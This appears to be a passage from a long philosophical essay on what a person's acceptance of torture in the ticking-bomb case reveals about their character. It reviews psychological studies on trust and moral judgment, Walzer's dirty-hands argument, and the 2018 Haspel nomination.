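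The results were very different for 81 people who worked on or studied moral philosophy at graduate level or above, among whom the two attitudes had a correlation of .75, probably because many had adopted a theory that supports both. The same view on torture may therefore suggest different things about a philosopher and someone who has never studied philosophy.

The captive in the questionnaire is innocent, while the captive in Ruth's case has hidden a bomb. McMahan would permit torturing the bomber but not the bomber's child, so he would presumably reject the questionnaire statement that Ruth's critics might use against her. More people can accept torture in her case without being indifferent to innocent victims, so we might expect support for it to be less strongly linked to callousness, but these figures don't show whether it is.

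### What a correlation of .30 says about one person

When two measures have a correlation of .30, differences in one account for about 9% of the differences in the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who accepts harm more readily than about 84% of people has a 62% chance of scoring above average for psychopathic traits, compared with 50% for a person chosen at random. The same person has a 15% chance of scoring in the top tenth, compared with 10%.

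That is close to the invented example, in which accepting torture raised the chance of callousness from 10% to 16%. If the correlation is .20, as it was for the footbridge dilemma, the chance of being in the top tenth is about 13%. A high score on such a questionnaire is also far from a diagnosis of psychopathy.

A difference this small may still matter in a large group. If an agency recruited 1,000 interrogators who all accepted harm as readily as this person, it could expect about 150 to be in the top tenth for psychopathic traits, instead of 100. It would have good reason to screen all its recruits, but hardly any reason to reject one for this opinion alone.

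### Obedience, hierarchy and prejudice

Other researchers have studied attitudes to torture directly, looking in particular at two outlooks, authoritarianism and social dominance orientation. *The Dark Side of Ideology*, a review of research on antidemocratic attitudes, describes authoritarianism as a combination of submission to established authorities, attachment to conventional norms, and aggression towards people who threaten or break those norms. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others.

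Lund University's *Why do some people find it easier to accept torture and assault* summarises two Swedish studies based on surveys of students and members of the armed forces. People with either outlook were more likely to accept torture and to say they could carry it out themselves. The researchers found that they were united mainly by a tendency to dehumanise people unlike themselves, in this case Muslims, and less by an urge to defend their own group.

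One of the studies, by Lindén, Björklund and Bäckström, asked about the American abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003. When the researchers considered authoritarianism and two aspects of social dominance together, only one aspect, the wish for some groups to dominate others, still predicted acceptance of the abuse. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of authoritarianism is due to that wish, which authoritarian people often have.

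Accepting what happened at Abu Ghraib is closer to accepting torture as a punishment than to Ruth's verdict, because nobody there was trying to find a bomb. We should therefore expect it to reveal more about a person than her verdict does. Lund University's summary also doesn't give the strength of the links, so we can't use it to estimate how likely any one supporter is to be prejudiced.

Events also affect people's answers about torture. Researchers who surveyed people just after the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels found more authoritarianism and more support for torture than when terrorism was less on people's minds, and the two were more strongly linked. An answer given soon after an attack may therefore reflect how someone reacts to a threat more than what they are like in calmer times.

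People who accept torture are not the only ones who favour their own side. Kahane's *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites studies in which ordinary people's willingness to sacrifice someone depended heavily on whether the people involved were foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives. Researchers could detect prejudice more easily by asking the same person about two captives who differed only in nationality or religion.

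### Rescue or punishment

Spino and Cummins (2014) ran three experiments on the ticking-bomb case and found that support for torture varied with how likely it was to succeed and whether the captive was guilty. Supporters who cared only about saving lives would have no reason to treat a guilty captive differently from an innocent one who had the same information. The effect of guilt suggests that some supporters also want retribution. Hassner describes similar findings by Carlsmith and Sood (2009), whose respondents were more willing to torture guilty detainees regardless of what they had read about its effectiveness. Miller and Perez (2019), reviewing earlier research, report that people who see torture as retribution support it more.

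But McMahan also thinks guilt matters, and he isn't trying to punish anyone. Researchers who vary only the captive's guilt can't distinguish people who accept his argument about liability from people who want revenge. It would help to ask whether officers may go on hurting the captive once he has told them where the bomb is. McMahan would have to say no, because hurting him would no longer prevent anything, while someone who thinks the bomber deserves to suffer might say yes.

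In Hassner's second survey, of 1,116 American adults, 76% again favoured keeping the suspect awake. When Hassner told these supporters that the interrogation might last a month, 39% of them withdrew their support. He asked why, and 61% of those who answered said that a month was too long to deprive someone of sleep. Only 34% said that the information would come too late or be out of date.

Many of these people had apparently not realised what they were approving. Of the supporters who had expected sleep deprivation to work within days, 46% changed their minds, compared with 21% of those who had expected it to take weeks or months. They may have been thoughtless at first, but many of them were not callous, because the suspect's suffering mattered to them once they knew how long it might last.

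The question's opening words, "You now learn", may have encouraged people to reconsider. But in Hassner's first survey, different people read different versions of the story, and support was also lower when the story mentioned a month (60% instead of 76%). That difference can't be due to people feeling they ought to revise an earlier answer.

Those who still supported sleep deprivation for a month are harder to interpret. Hassner asked which of several facts would be most likely to turn them against it. About half chose learning that the suspect was not a terrorist, and only 6% chose learning that the attack was not coming soon. So the urgency that makes the ticking-bomb case persuasive was not the main consideration for most of them. Another 16% said that none of the listed facts would change their minds. Their answer is more worrying than Ruth's verdict, although some may have been thinking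 of a fact that wasn't listed.

Hassner concludes that opponents of torture should talk about its cruelty instead of arguing that it doesn't work. In the first survey, support hardly fell, from 76% to 74%, when the suspect in the story would probably reveal nothing new. Yet Houck, McFarland and colleagues found in *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action* that people explaining their views on torture rely more on whether it works than on whether it is inherently wrong.

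These findings are compatible. Hassner's suspect could still help confirm what the CIA suspected, so nobody learned that torturing him would be useless. People can also defend torture because they think it works, then stop defending it because they find it cruel. If so, a supporter who talks only about results may care more about the captive than their arguments suggest.

Supporters may also be thinking of particular people they want to protect. Miller and Perez cite research by Houck and Conway (2013) in which believing that torture works increased respondents' support for it more when it might save someone they loved. A father who would allow torture to save his own daughter but not a stranger's treats the two girls unequally. But his answer is weak evidence that he is callous, because he gives it out of love for his daughter.

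### What we know about absolutists

Researchers have learned much less about absolutists, partly because most questionnaires and many polls don't separate them from people who think torture is rarely justified. Hassner came closer to separating them by asking those who opposed keeping the suspect awake what might change their minds. He offered four facts, including that the attack would kill many people, and 40% of the opponents, about a tenth of everyone surveyed, said none of the four would. Some of them might still have changed their minds in a more extreme case.

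The results on accepting harm also give a little indirect evidence about people who reject it. On average, they were slightly more sympathetic and scored slightly lower on psychopathic traits than people who accepted it. But they were no more generous with the imaginary bonus, and Kahane and colleagues classed 118 of the 185 people who rejected harm as low on impartial concern. Someone can refuse to harm a captive and still do very little for anyone else. None of these measures could distinguish Tomas, who refuses to torture for the captive's sake, from Greta, who refuses for her own sake.

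People with firm moral rules can also be harsh. While developing their questionnaire, Kahane and colleagues found that people with strict views about moral rules tended to hold other traditional views, including that criminals should get the punishment they deserve even if this protects nobody. Religious people were much less willing to depart from traditional morality (a correlation of −.48), but they were about as likely as anyone else to accept harming one person to save many.

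Some people may reject torture because that is the respectable thing to say, and a callous person can easily say it in a survey. In Bartels and Pizarro's study, students who tended to describe themselves in flattering terms were slightly less willing to sacrifice anyone, with a correlation of −.15. Martin's rejection of torture still counts slightly in his favour, even if it is mistaken. In the invented town, 30 of the 570 people who reject torture in the ticking-bomb case are callous, so learning that he is one of them would lower the chance that he is callous from 10% to about 5%.

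## How people judge those whose moral views they reject

Most people who hear Ruth's verdict will form an impression of her without working out how likely she is to be callous. Psychologists have studied how people form such impressions, but hardly any of the experiments concern torture. Most use the same kind of dilemma as the research on callousness, and participants say what they think of someone who kills one person to save several, or who says that doing so would be right.

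### When the right choice makes someone look worse

In *When It Takes a Bad Person to Do the Right Thing* (2013), Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum asked 137 adults about passengers in a lifeboat that would sink unless they threw an injured man overboard. Participants rated throwing him overboard as more moral (5.35 on a seven-point scale) than keeping him in the boat (3.71). But they rated the passengers who threw him overboard lower as people (4.43) than those who kept him (5.24). Ratings of the passengers as people correlated strongly with how much empathy participants thought the passengers had (.72), but ratings of the decision did not.

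Two more studies described a hospital administrator who could pay for an expensive operation to save a child or buy equipment that the hospital needed. Participants tended to approve of buying the equipment, but they thought an administrator who did so had less empathy and a worse character.

So someone could consistently agree with Ruth about the captive and still think less of her for her verdict. Throwing a man out of a boat is easier if you don't mind him drowning, so doing it is some evidence that you don't mind, even when it is the right thing to do. The passengers' average of 4.43 was slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants did not, on the whole, consider them bad people.

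People also separate the act from the person when both acts are wrong. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, told 68 students about two men who had learned that their girlfriends were unfaithful. John beat up his girlfriend, while Robert beat up his girlfriend's cat. The students thought John's act was worse but Robert had the worse character. For example, Robert seemed more sadistic to them. In a second study, 273 adults each read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100. They again judged John's act more harshly (80 against 73) and Robert's character more harshly (61 against 51).

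The students thought Robert's beating of a cat was the less common act, but those who thought it especially rare did not judge his character more harshly, so rarity alone does not seem to explain their stronger conclusions about him. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that people treat acts as signals of character, so an act that does little harm can still badly damage someone's reputation. In another of their studies, participants preferred to hire a more expensive chief executive when the other candidate had asked for a frivolous perk. Tannenbaum and colleagues also note that cruelty to animals does predict other antisocial behaviour, so people have some reason to be wary of Robert. Unlike Robert, who hurt an animal, Ruth has only given an opinion about an imagined case.

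### Trusting people who refuse to sacrifice anyone

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) found in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* that opinions alone can affect trust. Their participants read a stranger's answer to a moral dilemma and then played a trust game with that stranger. One player receives money and decides how much to send to the other. The experimenter multiplies this amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. The first player gains from sending money only if the second returns enough of it.

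| What the stranger accepted or rejected | Share of money sent if he rejected it | Share sent if he accepted it | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a train that will kill five (imaginary money) | 63% | 40% | 80% chose the one who rejected it |
| The same, with real money | 59% | 40% | 74% chose the one who rejected it |
| Dropping the man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him | 67% | 56% | 65% chose the one who rejected it |
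| Diverting the train onto a track where it will kill one worker | 53% | 59% (difference not significant) | No significant preference |
| Killing a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 51% | 64% | 59% chose the one who accepted it |

The trapdoor case shows that people are wary of more than a willingness to physically push a man to his death. Everett and colleagues think people trust those who refuse to use others as a mere means. The man on the footbridge saves the five only because his body stops the train, whereas the worker on the other track dies as a side effect. The soldier wants to die, so killing him respects his wishes. Participants still rated the stranger who would refuse to kill him as more moral, but they sent that stranger less money.

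If this explanation is right, we should expect people to distrust Ruth, because the officers would use the captive's pain as a means of finding the bomb. But observers who accept McMahan's argument about liability may not think that torturing a guilty man uses him as a mere means.

People's impression of those whose moral views they reject is partly favorable. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people tend to see those who refuse to sacrifice anyone as warm and those who accept the sacrifice as competent.

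Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *Trust, Trolleys and Social Dilemmas*, ran new experiments and again found that people had more trust in those who refused the sacrifice. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this as a success.

### Trusting people who agree with us

Most participants in the footbridge studies opposed pushing the man to his death, so the stranger they trusted more was usually the one who agreed with them. Everett and colleagues considered whether this agreement explained the trust but doubted it, because the minority who would push the man mostly trusted both strangers equally.

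Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that agreement mattered much more than this. They asked 930 people to imagine being a doctor in a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room full of patients. The ventilation system can clear the room only by sending the gas to where a single soldier will breathe it. Participants then played trust games with people who had supposedly accepted or rejected redirecting the gas.

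Participants who accepted harming the soldier trusted people who agreed with them about 1.2 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who disagreed. Those who rejected it favoured their own side by about 0.8 points. Because most participants accepted it, people who would harm the soldier were trusted more overall, the opposite of the footbridge result. The same explanation could account for Everett and colleagues' result for the trapped soldier, since three-quarters of their participants thought it right to kill him.

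Bostyn and colleagues also varied the details of the story. Trust differed slightly depending on the number of patients and whether the gas was deadly. It did not clearly depend on whether the harm to the soldier was a means of saving the patients or a side effect, which counts against Everett and colleagues' explanation. But this was not a strong test, because in the version where the soldier was a means, he unknowingly switched on the ventilation himself, which is very different from using a man's body to stop a train.

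The study also used only one basic story, and the researchers excluded a third of the people they had recruited, mostly for failing a question that may have been confusing. But including them made little difference, and a pilot study found the same preference for agreement in the footbridge case.

If Bostyn and colleagues are right, someone who distrusts Ruth because of her verdict may be reacting mainly to the disagreement. He might think he has noticed something cold about her, but a person who accepts torture could get a similar feeling about Martin and also take it as insight into his character.

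### Hesitating before the right choice

Anscombe thought that being willing to consider certain acts showed a corrupt mind, and ordinary observers seem to agree with her in some cases. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a large sum to save a dying boy and using it for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. But when he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking a long time. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it puts a price on a life, and the second a tragic one.

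Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) studied reactions to people who find a lost wallet. Participants thought better of someone who returned it immediately than of someone who hesitated first, but they judged someone who kept it less harshly if that person had hesitated. In *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, a review of this research, Bauman and Helzer (2023) write that people are less critical of someone who pauses before doing wrong. Whether the person returns the wallet or keeps it, a pause suggests that they felt some pull towards the other option.

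*Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) found that about three-quarters of people thought someone who resisted a temptation was less virtuous than someone who never felt it. Most people still preferred the person who was never tempted in cases that other participants had thought up to make overcoming temptation seem more virtuous. An earlier study by Starmans and Bloom found the opposite, but its comparison may have been odd. In one of its stories, a child tidied up her toys although she wanted to play with her friends, while the other child didn't like playing with her friends at all.

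People dislike signs that someone wanted to do wrong, but they do not object to effort itself. McManus and colleagues describe a study by Bigman and Tamir in which participants admired a man more if he had to get off his bus and run after a woman to return her wallet.

Ruth might therefore make a better impression if she said her verdict had been very hard to reach. In the study by Everett and colleagues, participants rated the stranger as more moral when he said this about pushing the man off the footbridge than when he said the decision was easy, though they did not send him significantly more money. Their reaction seems reasonable, because if Ruth found the question easy, she might resemble Colin, who gives the captive's pain no weight.

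Observers would be less fair in thinking worse of Martin for hesitating than in thinking worse of a man who is tempted to keep a wallet. That man wants the money for himself. Martin might hesitate because he is thinking of the people in the city, and it would be strange to admire him more if he never thought of them. The captive's agony and the lives in the city both matter morally, so Martin's choice is closer to the tragic choice between two boys than to the choice between a boy and a budget.

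### Disagreement as a sign of bad character

Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005), as Bauman and Helzer recount, told students that they were about to meet another student who strongly supported abortion rights. Each participant entered a room where the other student's bag and jacket lay on a chair, and took another chair from a stack. The experimenter then measured the distance between the two chairs. The more participants saw abortion as a moral issue, the further away they sat if they opposed it and the closer they sat if they supported abortion rights. This held even after the researchers controlled for how extreme and important the participants' opinions were. Wright and colleagues (2008) got similar results with other issues and with a student who opposed abortion.

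People who sit further away from someone they disagree with may only want to avoid an argument, but Bauman and Helzer give reasons to think that judgements of character are involved. People tend to experience their moral beliefs as facts that everyone ought to accept, so they are tempted to look for a fault in anyone who disagrees. Bauman and Helzer compare this with how we react when someone breaks a clear rule of behaviour. We learn more about a man who chats loudly at a funeral than about one who stays quiet like everyone else.

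This comparison also shows how observers can misjudge people for their views on torture. The man's behavior at the funeral reveals something about him because nearly everyone knows how to behave there. People disagree about torture, so Ruth's verdict doesn't set her apart in the same way. If her critic thinks it obvious that torture is always wrong, he will probably overestimate how much her verdict reveals about her. Someone who thinks it obvious that officers must save the city could make the same mistake about Martin.

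A low opinion of someone can affect how people interact with them. Bauman and Helzer's review describes an experiment by Menegatti and colleagues in which participants talked to a partner who seemed immoral, unsociable or incompetent. When the partner seemed immoral, participants copied his gestures less and had a more closed posture, and onlookers thought the conversation went less smoothly than with an unsociable or incompetent partner. A critic could meet Ruth, find her awkward and take this as confirming his suspicion, without realising that his own manner had contributed. Other studies in the review found that people credit those they like with better morals, even if they like them for unrelated reasons. Martin's good opinion of Ruth may therefore be partly due to their friendship.

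People often judge strangers' morals by their political party. The Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that 72% of Republicans considered Democrats more immoral than other Americans, and 63% of Democrats said the same about Republicans, up from 47% and 35% in 2016. Both groups could be right only if Americans who belonged to neither party were more moral than members of either. However, Pew asked about whole parties, so the results don't show how many people would condemn a neighbour for one opinion.

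People also judge others by what they say about moral truth. A moral objectivist thinks moral claims are true or false whatever any person or society believes, while a relativist thinks they are true only by the standards of some person or group. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) found that participants considered relativists more tolerant, more empathic and of better character than objectivists, but thought objectivists took morality more seriously. When the people being judged expressed views on particular issues, these judgements varied with whether participants agreed with them.

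Moss and colleagues suggest that objectivism signals unwillingness to tolerate disagreement, which we may welcome in an ally but not in an opponent. They also tested whether people choose their position to make a good impression. Participants changed their answers when the researchers asked them to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But they did not change their answers when they only learned that such a person would evaluate them, so it is unclear how much the wish to make a good impression affects what people normally say.

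Martin's belief that torture is always wrong doesn't require him to be intolerant, though it could easily make him seem so. He could be a relativist who thinks the rule has no exceptions but applies only in societies that accept it. Ruth could be an objectivist who thinks anyone who rejects torture in the ticking-bomb case is mistaken. Objectivism doesn't require intolerance either. If Martin thinks Ruth is wrong about a matter of fact, he can still enjoy her company and listen to her arguments.

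### How accurate the impressions are

These experiments show how people infer someone's character from their moral verdicts, but they can't show that those inferences are right. Participants might all distrust a man who would push someone off a footbridge, even if he is honest. To find out whether their distrust is justified, researchers have to compare it with how such people behave.

In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma...*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) compared how people behaved with how others expected them to behave. In one experiment, they gave people 20 cents and let them share it with a stranger. Other participants guessed that those who refused to drop a man through the trapdoor would give away 30% and that those who accepted doing so would give 24%. They actually gave 22% and 24%, a difference that was not significant. In a trust game with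 real money, people who refused returned 33% and people who accepted returned 34%. In Everett and colleagues' trapdoor study, participants had expected such people to return 41% and 34%.

In these games, people's expectations were roughly accurate for those who accepted the sacrifice but too high for those who refused it. If the same is true of torture, observers may overrate Martin more than they underrate Ruth. The amounts of money were tiny, though, and only 72 people in the trust game and 146 in the sharing game gave both a verdict and money. The games also don't show how anyone would treat a prisoner.

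Bostyn and Roets (2017) found a case where it did seem justified to trust people who refuse the sacrifice. These people were no more trustworthy than others in a trust game, but they contributed more in a public goods game, where each member of a group decides how much to put into a shared fund. Both games used imaginary money, so contributing more cost them nothing.

A person's answer to an imagined dilemma may also be a poor guide to what they would do in a real one. In an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), participants answered ten such dilemmas and later chose whether to let five live mice receive an electric shock or redirect it to a single mouse in another cage. The researchers did not actually shock any mice. According to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, participants' earlier answers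 were unrelated to what they did. Replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .15. A weaker link could still exist, and a choice about mice may not reveal how people would treat a man. But the result is a reason not to treat Ruth's verdict as a prediction of what she would do in an interrogation room.

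Observers also have some reason to suspect that Ruth lacks sympathy, but the link Kahane and colleagues found was weak, so they have far too little evidence to be sure.

Another reason for suspicion doesn't depend on feelings. In the Edge conversation *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman points out that someone who judges acts by their consequences might decide to break a rule in dealing with you. This is a sensible worry about someone who will break any rule whenever it seems useful. Ruth would allow torture only to save a city when nothing else would work, which gives her friends no reason to expect her to break a promise. But people who could come under suspicion have good reason to fear someone who accepts torture whenever it might produce useful information, even if he is kind to everyone he knows.

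Participants in these experiments also knew very little about the person they were judging. The stranger in Everett and colleagues' study defended his verdict on the footbridge case only by saying that "it is better to save five lives rather than one". He expressed no regret about the man who would die, and participants couldn't ask whether he felt any. Ruth's critic can ask her how hard she found the question, what she thinks the officers would owe the captive afterwards and what would change her mind. If he judges her character without asking, he is relying on as little information as the participants had.

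## Acting on the view, holding office and being a friend

Ruth's critic can take his time over these questions because her opinion does not affect what happens to any captive. It might if she became a minister or joined the police. People would then have more reason to ask what she believes, and acting on her belief might also change her.

### Walzer's guilty politician

Michael Walzer's problem of dirty hands is about a new politician who orders the torture of a rebel leader while believing that torture is always wrong. In *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973), the politician won office by promising to end a colonial war, and he often condemned torture during his campaign. The rebel knows, or probably knows, the location of bombs that will go off within 24 hours.

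Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, trace the example to the Algerian War of 1954 to 1962. Walzer explained in an interview that philosophers seemed to him to be making torture too easy for themselves, either by forbidding it absolutely or by adding up costs and benefits. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules against acts such as torture are real prohibitions. They are more than summaries of what usually works best.
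2. Breaking such a rule may sometimes be the best thing to do on the whole, and an official who refuses may fail the people he has undertaken to protect.
3. The rule still stands when he breaks it, so he does wrong even though he does what he ought to do.
4. A good person who has done wrong will feel bad about it and will also believe that he is guilty.
5. So if the politician accepts his guilt, that is evidence that he is good, and it is the only evidence he can offer.

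Walzer supports the third step by pointing to how people defend themselves. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he gives a good purpose for his actions but doesn't deny that they are cruel.

The fourth step draws on the practice of giving some soldiers in a firing squad rifles loaded with blanks, so that none of them knows whether he is really an executioner. Walzer is glad if this uncertainty comforts soldiers who rightly think the execution is justified. But a soldier might believe that the condemned man is innocent and take part anyway for some overriding reason. If the uncertainty comforts him too, Walzer doubts that he was ever serious about the man's innocence.

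On Walzer's view, two leaders could give the same order for the same reason and still differ in character. If one believes he has committed a terrible wrong and the other thinks he has nothing to answer for, the first may be a good person, but the second lacks something that a good person would have. If Ruth is at fault, then, it is more for thinking that officers could torture the captive innocently than for thinking that they should do it.

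Ruth might reply that she would be deeply sad about it. Walzer compares this with St Augustine's soldier, who grieves over killing in a just war but doesn't think he sins. He says we should expect more than sadness from the politician, because torture is wrong even when killing in a just war is not, and the prisoner in his example would not deserve torture even if he deserved punishment. McMahan, who thinks the bomber has made himself liable to torture, could answer that sadness is enough and that guilt would be a mistake. So we can't apply Walzer's test to Ruth until we know whether torturing the captive would wrong him.

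Martin passes the test of belief but might refuse to give the order. Walzer says we would not want to be governed by people who always refuse to give such orders. He also thinks that private citizens probably have a right to avoid positions that might require them to do terrible things. On this view, Martin could be a good man who ought not to run for office. Walzer later set a much higher threshold for war, saying leaders could deliberately kill innocent people only if the survival of their whole community was at stake. According to Nick and de Wijze, he still accepts a lower threshold in peacetime.

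### Right, wrong and cheap guilt

Many philosophers think Walzer contradicts himself, and he has said that some first-year courses assign his paper as an example of incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes Kai Nielsen, who calls the idea "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". Nielsen thinks a leader who has to choose between two evils should choose the lesser one, and that he does nothing wrong by choosing it, even if he feels guilty. An absolutist removes the contradiction in the opposite way, by saying the politician should never have given the order.

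Walzer's defenders answer that even a justified choice can wrong someone, as in Kramer's example of the broken lunch appointment. Separating the question of what one should do from the question of whom one has wronged removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that torture is ever what one should do.

Another way out is to say that some non-moral necessity, such as survival, can override morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a diary entry by Hanna Levy-Haas, written in the Belsen concentration camp, in which a fellow prisoner told her that morality did not apply there because survival came first. She understood the argument but rejected it, because accepting it would have meant betraying her principles to save her life. A minister who appeals to necessity has a less selfish reason, saving other people, but that is already a moral reason.

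The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that a good person would feel guilty about breaking an important moral rule, even when breaking it was right. He thought the feeling was useful because it stops people from breaking such rules too readily. On this account, a leader is better for feeling guilty about something he was right to do. Walzer objects that a leader who became convinced that his feeling of guilt was merely useful would have no reason to think he was guilty, and would probably stop feeling it.

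Guilt can also be too easy, as Walzer himself complains about the sociologist Max Weber's tragic political hero, who does terrible things with a heavy heart. Nobody else can tell how much the hero suffers, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". We suspect such people of hypocrisy or of enjoying their own pain, and Walzer says we are sometimes right.

Walzer prefers the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for their cause and accept that they must die for it. He doesn't think a politician must die, but he wants a definite penalty for a definite crime, much as people who break a law for reasons of conscience accept their punishment. He admits that nobody is in a position to impose it. But we can still look for signs of guilt that require some sacrifice from the politician, such as telling the public what he ordered, compensating the prisoner and resigning.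 If he hides the records and says in his memoirs that the decision haunts him, we can infer little from his guilt.

### The sincere interrogator

Walzer's politician signs an order, and someone else has to carry it out. The political theorist Tamar Meisels extends the problem of dirty hands to individual interrogators, while defending a categorical ban on torture. But an interrogator may do this work for years, and his employer has reason to keep him from feeling guilty about it.

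In a talk recorded at the University of Oxford, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale argued that training builds on recruits' existing beliefs and goals until torture seems to them to be part of being a good soldier. She was arguing against John Doris and Dominic Murphy, who think that training, group loyalty and dehumanising propaganda can leave soldiers unable to recognise that an order is wrong. Wolfendale objects that such pressures affect people differently. Some torturers enjoy the work, and others do it with something like disgust.

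She says this is more likely when the authorities have approved the practice and when the people who carry it out think their role requires obedience. It is also more likely when those people have learned to see the victims as less than human, when they use a euphemism such as "special treatment", and when they believe that someone else is responsible.

One of Wolfendale's examples is a Brazilian torturer whom the sociologist Martha Huggins interviewed. He told Huggins that he never used violence beyond what his conscience allowed, and called himself "a conscientious professional." Wolfendale contrasts him with an imaginary torturer who thinks his victims are scum and wants to punish them. She expects the two to behave very differently. The professional might stop when his rules told him to, so a prisoner could have some reason to prefer him. But his conscience, which might have made him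 refuse to torture, helps him continue.

Wolfendale thinks his sincerity doesn't excuse him, and she asks us to consider his victim. If we told the victim that she could not reasonably resent him because he thought he was doing right, we would be asking her to put his opinion of what he may do to her above her own. That is a good reason to let her blame him, whatever we decide about people like Felix who have had no part in torture.

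If Ruth became an interrogator, she would begin with a much narrower view than the Brazilian's. But her colleagues might have a wider view, and her superiors would decide which cases counted as emergencies. A person who keeps to a narrow exception when talking with a friend may find that harder when everyone around her treats the exception as routine.

Wooldridge (2020), in *Moral Integrity and Interrogational Torture in the War on Terror*, gives a different reason why an official's sincerity is not enough. He distinguishes officials' personal principles from the ones they take on with their job. A liberal democracy is committed to respecting persons and human rights, and officials who torture betray those commitments even if they are true to their own beliefs. So if Ruth tortured the captive, she could keep her personal integrity but would violate her professional integrity.

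This argument doesn't depend on absolutism, which Wooldridge says he could not prove. He allows that the ticking-bomb case may be a tragic dilemma in which every choice is wrong in some way. But officials also take on a duty to protect the public, so Walzer could say that refusing to torture would betray the office too. Wooldridge's argument is stronger in a country that has banned torture, because an official there has agreed to work under a rule that settles the conflict. If Ruth could not accept that rule, she should say so before taking the job.

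### When pain looks like guilt

Gray and Wegner (2010), in *Torture and judgments of guilt*, tested how being close to an apparent torture affects people's judgement of the victim. They recruited 88 people and excluded six who were suspicious. The participants heard about a woman who had rolled an eight-sided die in private and reported an eight, which would earn her $5.50 and her partner nothing. She might have cheated, and the experimenters said that stress often makes people confess. They then had her put her hand in ice water for 80 seconds. The woman was working with the experimenters, and she never confessed.

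Some participants met her briefly and then listened from the next room, as prison staff might. Others never met her and heard a recording, as they might on the radio. In each group, some heard her whimper and others heard her bear the cold calmly. Everyone then answered three questions about how likely she was to have cheated or lied and how immoral she seemed. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean participants judged her more guilty.

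| Participants | She seemed to be in pain | She seemed calm |
|---|---|---|
| Met her and listened from the next room | 3.10 | 2.43 |
| Heard a recording | 2.35 | 2.83 |

People close to the woman thought her guiltier if she was in pain, while people at a distance thought her less guilty. Gray and Wegner attribute the first result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of being involved in something that seems wrong. People can relieve it by deciding that the victim deserves to suffer. They attribute the second result to a tendency to see people as either victims or wrongdoers, but not both.

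The experiment had only about 20 people in each of its four conditions. None of the participants hurt the woman or chose to have her hurt, and ice water is much milder than what interrogators have done to prisoners. The groups also differed in both whether they had met her and whether they heard her live, so we can't tell which difference mattered. We shouldn't conclude from this study alone that real torturers come to see their victims as guilty.

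If they do, however, someone with Ruth's view could end up torturing an innocent man. She would allow torture only if the captive had planted the bomb. Suppose that she supervises an interrogation and the man screams but says nothing. He may know nothing. But if his pain makes him look guilty to her, she will be more likely to think he is holding out and to continue. In Harvard Magazine's *Torturers think victims expressing pain are guilty*, Gray describes a similar cycle, in which torture seems to work because it makes the victims look guilty, and so torturing more people seems to make sense.

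An absolutist who refuses to torture is safer from this mistake, since he doesn't need to know whether the prisoner is guilty. But if he gives in under pressure, he may have an even stronger motive to believe that the prisoner deserved it. Walzer's politician has the same motive, because he is supposed to go on believing that he wronged the prisoner when he could feel much better by deciding that he hadn't.

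Handing the decision to someone far away would not fully solve the problem. The people who heard the recording were no better judges, because whimpering in ice water is not evidence that someone is telling the truth about a die roll. Someone who had studied the evidence against the captive and had not heard him scream would be a safer choice.

### McCain and Haspel

People usually ask whether Ruth is a good person because they have to decide something else, such as whether to blame her, give her power, remain her friend or honour her. These decisions depend on different facts. Blame depends on what she has done and whether she had an excuse, while trusting her with power depends on what she is likely to do in a particular job. A case from 2018 shows how someone can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

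President Donald Trump nominated Gina Haspel, who had spent 33 years at the CIA, to become its director. KTAR's *McCain urges Congress to oppose Haspel nomination for CIA director* (2018) reports that she had run a secret site in Thailand where interrogators waterboarded terrorism suspects. Human Rights Watch (2018), which campaigns against torture, wrote that she supervised the interrogation of one of them, al-Nashiri. Haspel answered senators' written questions about this only in a classified document.

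At her hearing before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 9 May, Haspel promised not to restart the programme. She also said she would not allow the CIA to do anything she thought immoral, "even if it was technically legal" (CNN). Senator Kamala Harris asked whether the earlier techniques had been immoral. Haspel replied that CIA staff had used the legal tools available to them. When Harris pressed her, she said, "I support the higher moral standard we have decided to hold ourselves to" (KPBS, 2018).

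Harris also asked whether torture works. Haspel said she didn't believe it did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gina Haspel pledges she won’t let the CIA resume abusive interrogations* (2018). But she added that the CIA had got valuable information from al-Qaeda detainees, and that nobody could know whether the interrogation techniques had played a part. She refused to judge "the very good people who made hard decisions" at the time.

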